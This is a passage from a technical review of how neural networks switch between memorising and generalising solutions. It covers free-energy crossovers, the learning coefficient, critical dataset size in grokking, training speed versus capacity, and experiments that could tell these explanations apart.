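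The choice of penalty matters more for extrapolation. If both versions use $\alpha = 0.5$ and give a crossover at 100,000 steps, making the loss gap 100 times smaller moves the crossover to a billion steps with the constant penalty and to about 3.7 billion with the logarithmic one.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a 1% error in the loss gap changes the crossover by 2% in Wurgaft and colleagues' version and by just over 1% in Watanabe's formula at large sample sizes.

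Wurgaft and colleagues trained some urn models for up to 10 million steps, with a learning rate that fell over time. In these runs, the last two switches they observed came later than the formula predicted. They attribute the delay to the learning rate schedule, whose benefit seemed to fade in long runs. A growing penalty would also cause such a delay, and there isn't enough data to tell the two explanations apart.

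### Depth and the range of training tasks

There is less evidence on depth. Raventós and colleagues added layers to their small model and found that the task threshold rose, as it did when they widened the embedding. A later experiment on a related transition found no effect of depth.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) limited the range of the training tasks instead of their number. Every task was a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere. They trained the transformer only on tasks within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction and tested it on tasks on the opposite side. When $\phi$ was small, the transformer learned a specialised method that failed on the far side. When $\phi$ was about 120° or more, it performed well everywhere. This threshold was about the same with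 two, three and ten layers.

If a crossover between a specialised and a general solution causes this change, the result could mean that depth affects neither gap, or that it changes both by similar percentages, since the crossover depends mainly on their ratio.

A third possibility is that the ratio does change but the angle hardly responds. The specialised solution's advantage in loss falls very steeply near 120°. Before the model has seen any example, the best general prediction is zero, while a specialised model can use the average training task. The reduction in expected squared error is the squared length of that average vector, which we can calculate exactly:

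| Training angle | Share of all tasks in the training range | Specialised solution's advantage before any example |
|---|---|---|
| 105° | 78% | 0.015 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.0014 |
| 135° | 99% | 0.00003 |

Goddard and colleagues trained models at intervals of 15°, and this part of the loss gap changes by a factor of 10 or more over one such interval. Depth could therefore change the ratio of the two gaps severalfold and still leave the transition in the same interval. The number of tasks is a more sensitive scale because the loss gap changes more gradually along it, and Raventós and colleagues did see an effect of depth on that scale.

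The two transitions also involve different solutions. A model that specialises in part of the sphere still works on new tasks from that part, so it has not memorised a list. The finding on depth therefore does not contradict the results on width or show how depth affects memorisation.

### Measuring each gap directly

Separating the two gaps requires measuring the loss and $\lambda$ of both solutions at each width. For example, with a list of 64 tasks, one could train a model of each width on the list until it memorises, and a second model of the same width on new tasks in every sequence so that it learns ridge regression. Comparing the two models' losses and estimated $\lambda$ on the same new sequences from the 64 tasks would give both gaps.

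Suppose the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap is half as large in a wide network as in a narrow one. If the loss gap is responsible, the difference in loss between the memorising model and the less accurate ridge model will double, perhaps from 0.5 to 1.0, while the difference in $\lambda$ stays the same. If the complexity gap is responsible, the difference in $\lambda$ will halve while the losses stay the same. Comparing networks with two and ten layers in the same way would answer the question for depth.

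$\lambda$ is harder to estimate for the ridge model. This model is not at a minimum of the loss on sequences from a fixed list, because the loss falls as soon as the model begins to memorise, so the sampler may drift away from it. A ridge model trained on unlimited tasks may also have a different $\lambda$ from the temporary ridge stage of a model that later memorises. Repeating the estimate on checkpoints from that stage would test whether they differ.

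A check that needs less compute could use existing models. It would refit Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, replacing the ideal losses with those that networks of each width achieve. If $\beta$ then no longer changed with width, the loss gap would be enough to explain the extra memorisation. If $\beta$ still fell, the direct estimates of $\lambda$ would show whether the complexity gap had narrowed. If neither gap changed, the wider network must have switched earlier for another reason, such as a different constant or faster training.

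## Checking the prediction on the data needed for grokking

In the regression experiments, the memorising solution had the lower loss. In grokking, a network memorises its training data long before it generalises, but memorising the data and learning the underlying rule both bring the training loss close to zero. Grokking is therefore a limiting case of the crossover calculation, in which the loss gap on the training data almost vanishes and the choice between the two solutions depends on their complexity.

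The switch also goes in the opposite direction. In regression, the list of tasks stayed the same however long training lasted, so memorising it eventually became the better solution. In a grokking experiment, each extra training example is one more thing to memorise, so more data favours the rule.

### Deriving the critical dataset size

If two solutions fit the training set equally well, the free energy of each is roughly minus the logarithm of the prior weight of the parameter settings that fit in that way. Call this the solution's cost. Suppose that memorising costs $c$ per example and the rule costs $R$, whatever the size of the dataset. (Strictly, the rule's cost rises with $\lambda \log n$, but that is slow.) The costs are equal at

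$$n_{\text{crit}} = \frac{R}{c}.$$

This is the *critical dataset size*. Memorising has the lower free energy below it, and the rule has the lower free energy above it.

Most grokking experiments use modular addition, such as $(a+b) \bmod 113$. This task has 12,769 input pairs and 113 possible answers, so storing arbitrary answers takes at least $\log 113$, or about 4.7 nats, per example on average. With $c = 6$ and $R = 12{,}000$, the critical size is 2,000 examples.

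A larger network may lower $R$, $c$, or both. If $R$ falls by 20%, the critical size falls from 2,000 to 1,600. If $c$ falls by 20%, the critical size rises to 2,500. If both fall by 20%, it stays at 2,000. Under this derivation, the critical size can therefore rise or fall as networks grow.

### Cost as parameter norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of a critical dataset size in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They compare mechanisms by parameter norm, the length of the weight vector, not by $\lambda$. Raising the score of the correct answer lowers the loss but takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training with weight decay therefore favours whichever mechanism produces high scores with the smaller norm. Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises. Otherwise the network would use the rule from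 the start and there would be no delay.

Varma and colleagues measured the norms separately by training some one-layer transformers on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on large sets of correct sums, from which the networks learned the rule. For a given score, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store. The norm of the networks that had learned the rule did not depend on the number of examples.

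Varma and colleagues ran two further experiments near the critical dataset size. In one, they took a network that had generalised and continued training it on a small subset of its data. When the subset was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on new pairs fell almost to zero, which they call *ungrokking*. In the other, they trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with only partial accuracy on new pairs, which they call *semi-grokking*.

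Under a Gaussian prior, the squared norm contributes to the constant in the free energy, not to $\lambda \log n$. Varma and colleagues predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the critical dataset size, because it multiplies both solutions' penalties equally. The ungrokking curves for different strengths almost coincided. If $\lambda \log n$ had contributed much, a stronger penalty on the norm should have moved the threshold. The critical size measured in ordinary training may therefore differ from the posterior's.

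Weight decay matters more when networks train from scratch. For one modulus, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that models never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found grokking only within a narrow range of weight decay strengths. These results need not contradict Varma and colleagues, because a network trained from scratch also has to find the rule, whereas a network in an ungrokking test has already learned it. Some networks grok without any weight decay, which is a harder problem for the norm account. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias.

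### Wider networks that need less data

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended this account to networks of different sizes. They trained one-layer transformers with hidden widths from 32 to 64 on addition modulo 113, using 2,000 to 4,000 examples and 11 random seeds per setting. Networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to reach near-perfect accuracy on new pairs, while those of width 32 needed about 4,000.

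Each network's capacity, measured as the number of random labels it could memorise, rose with width. The experiments fall into four patterns, depending on this capacity and the critical size.

| Pattern | Amount of data | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than it can memorise | Memorises part of the data, then partly generalises | Width 8, 3,000 examples |
| Ungrokking | Below the critical size | Memorises everything and never generalises | Width 32, 2,600 examples |
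| Semi-grokking | Near the critical size | Memorises, then partly generalises | Width 32, 3,000 examples |
| Grokking | Above the critical size but within capacity | Memorises, then generalises almost perfectly | Width 64, 3,000 examples |

With 2,600 examples, accuracy on new pairs rose with width, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then rose again. Very narrow networks generalised a little because they could not memorise everything. With 4,000 or more examples, accuracy rose steadily with width. Fitting a trend to widths 8 to 32 with 2,600 examples would give the wrong direction for width 64.

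Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random labels. Networks then generalised on addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than before. Both solutions have to store the random labels, so storing them should have little effect on which solution is more efficient. Efficiency alone therefore can't easily explain the shift, which suggests that limited capacity or slow training also affected the result.

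### Larger language models that need more data

Zhu, Fu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024). They trained small transformers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. As width rose from 16 to 256, the networks needed a larger share of the reviews to reach the same accuracy. Networks with more layers also needed more data.

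| | Huang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Sentiment of film reviews |
| Possible answers | 113 | 2 |
| Widths compared | 32 to 64 | 16 to 256 |
| Sign of the critical size | Near-perfect accuracy on new pairs | About 80% accuracy on new reviews |
| Effect of a wider network | Critical size falls | Critical size rises |

The two papers define their figures differently, and neither figure is the dataset size at which the two solutions are equally efficient. Huang and colleagues' figure marks the upper end of a semi-grokking range that spans about 1,000 examples, which may partly explain why it is much higher than Varma and colleagues' estimate for the same task. Zhu and colleagues' figure is a point on a gradual curve, and even their smallest datasets gave about 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

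The task probably matters more than the definition. Zhu and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer of width 128 on addition modulo 113, and it grokked with 2,000 examples. That continues the downward trend in Huang and colleagues' results, from 4,000 examples at width 32 to 3,000 at width 64, although the training settings may have differed.

On film reviews, the general solution is only approximate. The network reached about 87% accuracy on new reviews, so a network that fits every training label must also memorise exceptions. Storing one of two equally likely labels takes 1 bit. Recording where an 87% accurate rule fails takes about 0.56 bits per review, so the rule saves only 0.44 bits. The rule for modular addition saves all 6.8 bits per example. A sentiment rule that took as many bits to store would therefore need about 15 times as many examples before it gave a net saving.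 It may also take more bits to store as width increases, if wider networks pick up more word patterns, whereas the rule for addition stays the same.

Training time could produce either trend. To slow generalisation enough to observe it, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by 10 and used a weight decay of 0.01. With their learning rate of 0.001, weight decay shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000 per step, so undoing the tenfold increase takes about 230,000 steps. In their main example, accuracy jumped after about 350,000 steps. If wider networks need more shrinking, stopping all networks at the same step would make the wider ones appear to need more data.

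For modular arithmetic, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that the time small transformers take to generalise on modular division is roughly inversely proportional to their parameter count. Smaller datasets also slow generalisation, so a narrow network may fail at 3,000 examples only because training ended too soon. An ungrokking test at each width would reduce this problem, because the network would start with the rule already learned and the test would check whether it keeps it.

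The evidence on depth is no clearer. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found that, on addition modulo 97, plain four-layer networks failed to generalise, while eight-layer networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, succeeded. Depth and ease of training changed together, so the comparison does not show how depth alone affects either solution.

### When more data slows generalisation

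Above the critical size, more data makes the rule increasingly favourable, but it does not always make a network learn the rule faster. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in the score matrix that biologists use to align two DNA sequences. The networks reached high accuracy on new sequences in the fewest updates when the dataset was of intermediate size, and they needed more updates when it was larger. On three-digit multiplication, the benefit of more data levelled off but did not reverse.

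To see how much the networks were memorising, So and colleagues added four random bits to each answer. The networks took longer to memorise these bits as the dataset grew. With larger datasets, they fitted the matrices before the random bits, which suggests that they were already using part of the rule.

A simpler task offers a second explanation. In the cellular automaton called Rule 90, each cell's next value is 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match, so neither neighbour alone predicts it. In a small random sample, however, one neighbour will predict the answer slightly better than chance, an accidental correlation that fades as the sample grows. When So and colleagues introduced such correlations deliberately, the networks learned the rule sooner and applied it correctly to unbiased data.

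So and colleagues define the critical size as the smallest tested dataset on which at least one run reaches the required accuracy within 50,000 updates. This size therefore depends on the training budget as well as on the costs. If the slowdown is strong enough, a network could succeed with a medium dataset but run out of updates with a large one. The free energy cannot explain that pattern, because it always favours the rule more as data accumulates.

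### λ in quadratic networks

None of these dataset-size experiments measured $\lambda$. Cullen and colleagues derived $\lambda$ for networks that learn addition modulo $p$ with one hidden layer of $K$ neurons, each of which squares its total input. Each neuron has $2p$ incoming weights and $p$ outgoing weights.

Early in training, the network may be in the *lazy* regime, where the hidden layer barely changes and the output layer does the fitting. Only the outgoing weights count, so $\lambda$ is at most $pK/2$. In the *feature-learning* regime, the incoming weights adapt too. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four changes nothing, which leaves $3p-1$ constraints per neuron:

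$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1).$$

For $p = 53$ and $K = 300$, Cullen and colleagues' results put $\lambda$ between 2,783 and 7,950 for the lazy, memorising solution and at 23,700 for the feature-learning, generalising one. This is the wrong order for grokking, because the generalising solution should have the lower $\lambda$. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use only $k$ of its neurons, in which case $k$ replaces $K$ in the formula. The generalising solution then has the lower $\lambda$ only if it uses at most about 100 of the 300 neurons. The lazy formula also assumes a frozen hidden layer, so the two values apply to different parameter spaces and their difference does not measure a true gap in complexity.

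A rough count for the full network gives a fairer comparison. Fitting $N$ examples exactly fixes $pN$ output values, so a typical memorising solution has $\lambda \approx pN/2$. A rule that uses $k$ neurons has $\lambda \approx k(3p-1)/2$, leaving out the spare neurons. The two are equal when

$$N \approx 3k.$$

If the rule uses 100 neurons at every width, the critical size is about 300 examples and does not depend on width. If it uses a fixed share of the neurons, the critical size rises in proportion to width. If it uses all of them, the critical size is about $3K$, which is also the largest number of examples the network has enough parameters to memorise. Above that size, it could not memorise the data before learning the rule, so it would not grok.

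In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the final $\lambda$ rose linearly with width, even though networks of every width generalised. This suggests that wider networks use more neurons for the rule. By the rough count, the critical data size should then rise with width. Zhu and colleagues found such a rise in larger models, but Huang and colleagues did not. However, the count applies to networks with squared activations trained on squared error, and it ignores parameter norm, so it cannot establish how critical data size changes with model size in transformers.

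The final $\lambda$ also rose linearly with $p$. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* notes that an earlier hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, found the same pattern.

How the critical size grows with the modulus $p$ depends on whether the network learns features. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that networks in a lazy-type regime need a constant fraction of all $p^2$ pairs, so going from $p = 53$ to $p = 113$ requires about 4.5 times as many examples. Networks that learn features can generalise from far fewer. In a transformer with about 12,000 parameters, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that the fraction of examples needed depended more on the modulus than on how the task combined its inputs. It also abandoned three conclusions from single runs after repeating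 them with at least ten seeds, so any critical size based on one run per setting may be unreliable.

### Transitions at equal loss

When two solutions have the same loss, the crossover equation reduces to $\log n = -\Delta c/\Delta\lambda$, and increasing $n$ can only cause a switch to the solution with lower $\lambda$. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* attributes these "Type-B" transitions to the lower-order terms of the free energy, which must favour the more complex solution, M, when $n$ is small.

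M can have the lower constant for several reasons. Its weights may be smaller and so have higher density under a Gaussian prior. The loss may curve less steeply around M, leaving more volume close to the minimum. There may also be many separate versions of M, such as different lookup tables that agree on the training data, and their posterior probabilities add up.

The multiplicity term, $-(m-1)\log\log n$, can have the same effect, but only if the two values of $\lambda$ are close. If M's multiplicity is higher by 1 and its $\lambda$ is higher by 0.25, M leads until about 5,500 examples. If its $\lambda$ is higher by more than about 0.37, this term alone can never put M ahead.

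For grokking, the equal-loss formula applies to a fixed training set, where $n$ is the number of repeated draws from it. Adding a new example makes the two solutions' losses unequal, because a network that has memorised the old examples will probably get the new one wrong. The critical dataset size therefore comes from the resources needed to memorise each example, not from this formula.

Cullen and colleagues saw the corresponding pattern during SGD training. In 100 runs with $p = 53$ and 1,024 hidden neurons, the estimated $\lambda$ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new pairs increased and training accuracy hardly changed. This fits a move between solutions of equal loss, but the dataset was fixed, so a growing sample size did not cause the move.

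Crossovers between solutions with equal loss are particularly hard to extrapolate to another model size. If the difference in $\lambda$ is 20 and the difference in constants is 150, the crossover is at about 1,800 draws. Raising the difference in constants by 10% moves it to about 3,800. By comparison, a 10% change in the ratio of the gaps usually moves an ordinary crossover by only 11 or 12%. In some wide networks, the constants grow with width.

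## Recognising when training speed or capacity sets the crossover

A free-energy calculation identifies the solution with the most posterior weight, but SGD has to reach that solution from its starting point in a limited number of steps. If a competing solution forms faster, the network may keep it for the whole run. An earlier switch in a larger network could therefore come from a change in training speed while both gaps stay the same.

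The free energy can account for limited capacity, but it does not include training speed. A network too small to store a long list has a higher achievable loss for its memorising solution, so the loss gap already includes the effect of capacity if we calculate it from achievable losses instead of ideal ones.

### How SGD differs from posterior sampling

According to Cullen and colleagues, SGD samples approximately from a *tempered* posterior when the steps are small, the batches are random and much smaller than the dataset, and the gradient noise varies slowly across parameter space. A tempered posterior gives the loss more or less weight than Bayes' rule would. A higher learning rate lowers this weight, and a larger batch raises it. Developers often lower the learning rate for larger models, which changes the weight even if the data stay the same.

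Real training may never reach the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think training probably does not sample from it. SGLD, the sampler used to estimate $\lambda$, would do so in principle but would take unrealistically long.

SGD also spreads out differently from the posterior within a region. Near a minimum that fits the data, the gradient noise is roughly proportional to the curvature, so SGD wanders about equally far in steep and flat directions, whereas the posterior extends ten times as far in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that volume governs how often training ends in one basin instead of another, but not where it settles inside a basin. That would be enough to rank solutions by volume.

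*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) gives some theoretical support for a preference for degenerate solutions. It shows that, at small learning rates, noise pulls the parameters along the set of minima towards its more degenerate parts. This result applies to solutions with equal loss and does not predict when a network will leave one region for another with lower loss. The proof also does not cover activation functions such as ReLU.

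The amount of noise matters too. *Phase Transitions in Attention* points out that training forever with a little noise, and then reducing the noise to zero, can give a different result from training without noise from the start. Without noise, the network can stay permanently in the first valley it enters.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues conjecture that every SGD switch has an underlying posterior crossover. They call this the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. An SGD switch normally lowers the loss, so a corresponding posterior crossover usually requires the second solution to have a higher $\lambda$. A switch that lowered both the loss and $\lambda$ would count against the hypothesis, unless the constant had favoured the first solution at small sample sizes.

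The hypothesis does not imply the reverse. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, but they suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at each step. If the chance were one in a billion per step, only one in 4,000 runs of 250,000 steps would make the move.

The counterpart also need not occur at the sample size used for training. SGD moved from the ordinary pentagon to the variant with a fixed sixth output while training on 1,000 examples, but the published losses and values of $\lambda$ imply that the posterior crossover for that pair is at about 1,600 examples. The hypothesis therefore only limits which switches we should expect.

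### A race between copying and memorising

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studied a threshold that depends on learning speed, though it looks like a capacity limit. Nguyen and Reddy made a fixed list of random items, each with one of two labels. A small transformer read 100 labelled items from the list, then one of those items again without its label. It could predict the missing label by copying it from the prompt or by memorising the labels of the whole list. It memorised when the list had far fewer than 10,000 items and learned to copy when the list had far more.

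To explain this, they analysed a simpler model in which an attention circuit copies, a separate feed-forward circuit memorises, and the model adds their outputs. The copying circuit initially learns at a rate proportional to $c(t)$, the average probability that the memorising circuit gives to the wrong label at time $t$. As memorising improves, $c(t)$ falls and leaves less error for the copying circuit to learn from. Copying forms once

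$$2\int_0^t c(t')\,dt' \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0},$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the prompt and $\beta_0$ is the initial strength of the copying circuit's attention.

With $N = 100$ and $\beta_0 = 0$, the right-hand side is about 251. Suppose $c(t)$ starts at 1/2 and decays exponentially with time constant $T$, so the left-hand side can never exceed $T$. Copying then forms at about time 290 if $T$ is 1,000 and at about 865 if $T$ is 260, but it never forms if $T$ is 250. A small difference in $T$ near the threshold therefore determines whether copying forms. In about 250 runs near the threshold, copying either formed fairly early or did not form during training.

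We can use the same equation to tell whether speed or capacity is the limit. If the network can never fully memorise the list, the left-hand side grows without limit and copying always forms eventually. Nguyen and Reddy call this the capacity-constrained case. They measured $c(t)$ for lists of 500 to 50,000 items, and its total was finite for every list length. Given enough time, the memorising circuit could therefore learn lists five times as long as the threshold.

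That total grew roughly as the list length to the power 0.7, so the theory predicts that the threshold grows as $N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent in the original transformer was 1.41. This is strong evidence for a race in Nguyen and Reddy's network, though they do not rule out a role for capacity in other networks.

A larger network could shift such a threshold without a change in capacity. If widening the network cut the time needed to memorise every list by 20% and did not affect the copying circuit, the threshold would rise by about 38%. This might also explain why wider networks memorised more in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues.

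Initialisation could also shift the threshold, which would fall by about 25% if $\beta_0$ were raised by 0.2. Initial weights usually shrink as networks widen, but whether a given circuit starts out weaker depends on the architecture, so its initial strength needs measuring at each size.

Speed also matters after copying has formed. The copying circuit then predicts most of the labels, which slows memorising by a factor of $e^{w}$, where $w$ is the strength of the circuit's output. At $w = 5$, memorising is about 150 times slower. In the theory, copying fades only if weight decay acts on $w$. A memorising solution could therefore take an impractically long time to appear, even if its free energy is much lower.

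### Two thresholds in one transformer

Training speed and capacity can both matter in the same network. Gibson and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed list of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own random table of transition probabilities. The model reads up to 256 states and can use four strategies to predict the next state after each one.

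| | Using state frequencies | Using pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict common states | Count what followed the current state earlier |
| Memorising | Identify the chain, then recall its table | Identify the chain more reliably, then recall its table |

The models begin by predicting common states. What they do next depends on the number of chains:

- **Below about 94 chains,** the model memorises, first using state frequencies and later pairs.
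- **Between about 94 and 7,000,** it abruptly learns to count pairs and only later memorises.
- **Above about 7,000,** Gibson and colleagues expect it to go on counting pairs indefinitely.

Cutting the model's connections one at a time revealed a separate circuit for each strategy. To count pairs, the model uses an *induction head*, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. To memorise using pairs, it averages information about all the pairs into a *task vector* that identifies the chain, and a later feed-forward layer turns this vector into a prediction. Replacing the task vector with one from another chain made the model predict according to that chain.

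### Why speed sets the first threshold

Gibson and colleagues propose that the threshold near 94 chains depends on how quickly each circuit forms, rather than on loss alone. The loss of memorising from frequencies does eventually rise above that of counting pairs, because state frequencies identify a chain less reliably as the list grows. But memorising also takes longer with more chains, while the time needed to form the induction head hardly depends on their number. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives more weight, which also weakens the gradient that trains the other. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, identical except for their random starts, some formed an induction head early and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Nguyen and Reddy's experiment produced a similar split.

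Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation with two interventions. In the first, they cut the gradient to a tenth on the part of the induction head that attends to the previous state, and trained for ten times as long. The threshold roughly doubled, to around 190 chains. In the second, they told the model which chain had produced each sequence, which sped up memorising. The threshold rose about tenfold, to around 940.

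The gradient experiment is the better test, even though its effect was smaller. It left the architecture, the data and the output for any given weights unchanged, so every solution kept the same loss, $\lambda$ and prior weight, and no free-energy calculation could predict the shift. Supplying the chain's identity, by contrast, adds an input and new parameters, and the network can memorise without working out the chain. That could lower the memorising solution's loss and $\lambda$ as well as make it faster to learn, so a posterior account would also predict a higher threshold.

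The model ends up memorising on both sides of this threshold, but training takes a different route on each. Just below 94 chains, the model memorises directly, while just above 94 it counts pairs for a while first. A posterior prediction that memorising eventually wins would be correct on both sides but would not describe the temporary pair-counting stage.

When the induction head forms also depends on the training method. In simplified networks trained with SGD to predict only at the end of a sequence, the formation time grew roughly as $N/\log N$, where $N$ is the sequence length. When the networks instead predicted after every state and trained with AdamW, the time stayed nearly constant as $N$ increased. Larger initial attention weights made the circuit develop much faster. Changing the optimiser or the initial weights between model sizes may therefore move the first threshold without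 changing either gap.

### Capacity and the second threshold

The threshold near 7,000 is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured the wait between the appearance of pair counting and the point at which the training loss fell below what pair counting can achieve, which requires memorising. With $K$ chains, the wait grew roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(K_2^* - K)^2},$$

and the best fit put $K_2^*$ at about 7,000. If this is right, the wait is four times as long at 4,000 chains as at 1,000, and 36 times as long at 6,000, apart from an offset in the fit.

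A second estimate came from counting how many chains the model had memorised. Beyond about 256 chains, it memorised only some of them, and the fraction it would memorise after unlimited training fell steadily as the number of chains grew. A straight line through the results reaches zero near 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both rely on extrapolation.

Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to limited capacity. In the crossover calculation, the lowest loss the memorising solution can reach rises with the number of chains until it equals the loss of pair counting, which reduces the loss gap to zero. Beyond that number of chains, more data cannot make memorising overtake pair counting.

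The diverging wait is consistent with a capacity explanation, but a free-energy trade-off could also produce it. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula with $\alpha = 0.5$, the crossover time is proportional to the inverse square of the loss gap. If the gap shrinks in proportion to $K_2^* - K$ and the complexity penalty changes little, the formula gives the same curve.

### Which dimensions raise the capacity

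To find out what limits memorising, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model of the memorising circuit. Its encoder receives each pair of neighbouring states directly, and the model averages the encoder's outputs into a task vector. A decoder then predicts the next state from this vector and the current state. They looked for the number of chains at which this model could no longer reach a lower training loss than pair counting.

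| Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Second hidden layer in the encoder | Almost none |
| Second hidden layer in the decoder | Rises from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Larger task vector, below 100 dimensions | Rises roughly exponentially |

Recognising a chain appears to be easy compared with retrieving its table. Adding a layer can therefore leave the threshold unchanged or raise it tenfold or more, depending on where the layer goes. A forecast based on total parameter count would miss this difference.

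These tests changed only the smaller model. In the full transformer, the size of the task vector is tied to the model's width. The transformer's decoder has one hidden layer, compared with two in the reference version of the smaller model. The tests ran for a fixed 400,000 steps, so a deeper decoder may have passed partly because it learned faster.

A larger task vector also changes what the circuit can do. A transition table for ten states has 100 entries, so once the task vector has about 100 dimensions, the circuit can store the transition frequencies it observes and generalise to new chains without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues restricted the second attention layer of the full transformer to averaging and confirmed that this way of generalising appears once the model is wide enough. A study across widths should therefore check which mechanism is responsible at each size before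 treating "generalising" as a single solution.

### Generalising as unfinished memorising

In their account of in-context regression, Turnbull and Simon argue that generalising is an early stage of memorising, so the two do not compete to be learned first. If they are right, a model that generalises has underfitted its training tasks.

Their theory makes unusual predictions about which lists of tasks are hard to memorise. They chose four tasks in three dimensions so that the tasks' average was zero and their spread was the same in every direction. A network with fixed random features learned to generalise from these tasks and had not memorised them after a billion training samples, even though four tasks would seem easy to store.

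They tested a transformer with 12 layers and 256 training tasks, varying the list's *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. With an ordinary random list, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then memorised. When they reduced the departure from normal kurtosis to 30% of its original size, memorising began later. When they removed the departure entirely, the transformer stayed near ridge regression for the whole run.

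On this account, a larger network might memorise earlier simply because it gets further through the same sequence of terms in a given number of steps. But this cannot fully explain every task. In the experiments with Markov chains, generalising and memorising used different circuits, and slowing one circuit changed which came next. Solutions may develop gradually in regression but compete with each other in Markov chain tasks.

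### Tests that tell the explanations apart

Suppose a threshold between generalising and memorising changes with model size. Four kinds of experiment can help to find the cause.

| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow one circuit at a fixed size | Threshold moves | Speed helps to set it |
| | Threshold stays | Capacity, or a trade-off between loss and complexity |
| Start training from each solution | Both runs end in the same solution | SGD favours that solution, given time |
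| | Each run keeps its own solution | A barrier or slow training makes the outcome depend on the start |
| | Memorising cannot match the generalising loss | Capacity |
| Train for longer | Threshold keeps moving | The shorter runs had not finished |
| | Threshold stops moving | Capacity, a stable preference, or an early race that training cannot undo |
| Sample from the posterior | Samples favour a solution that SGD misses | SGD's route or speed |
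| | Samples and SGD agree | The posterior is a reasonable guide at this size |

Slowing the whole network is a poor version of the first test. It delays both circuits, so the same one may still win, and it changes the balance between loss and noise. Gibson and colleagues avoided both problems by reducing the gradient on one circuit. They also checked that the competing circuit still learned at its usual speed.

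A similar experiment could explain a difference between two sizes. The experimenter would slow the memorising circuit in a wide network until it memorised short lists only as fast as the one in a narrow network. If the threshold then fell to the narrow network's value, speed would be enough to explain the difference. If it stayed higher, the experimenter would next measure the loss gap and the complexity gap at each width.

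Starting from each solution is harder when the network has never memorised a list of the required length. One could train it on 1,000 Markov chains until it memorised them, then add chains in stages, up to 8,000. If its loss stayed below that of pair counting, the limit of 7,000 would be too low. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence for the limit, because training might not have found the best weights.

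If training follows a gradual process like the one Turnbull and Simon describe, a run that starts from the generalising solution should move smoothly towards memorising, adding simpler terms first. A long plateau followed by a sudden change of circuit would better fit a competition between the two solutions.

Longer training cannot prove that a switch will never happen, but it can test a forecast. The diverging part of the wait should be nine times as long at 5,000 chains as at 1,000 if $K_2^*$ is 7,000, but only 3.2 times as long if $K_2^*$ is 10,000. The learning rate should stay constant in such a test, since a rate that falls towards zero could stop a switch already under way.

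Posterior sampling gives the most direct comparison, as long as chains started from each solution end up with the same proportions. If each chain stays where it began, as most did in the six-input network at 4,000 examples, we can't tell from the result which solution the posterior favours.

For networks too large to sample this way, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around a trained network by moving away from it in many directions and recording how far the weights can change before the outputs differ too much. Comparing solutions this way would require extremely precise estimates. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate the chance of drawing a network that behaves almost identically at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, which contributes about 830 million to the free energy. An error of one part in a million would change that by 830, whereas a difference of only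 5 is enough to strongly favour one solution over another.
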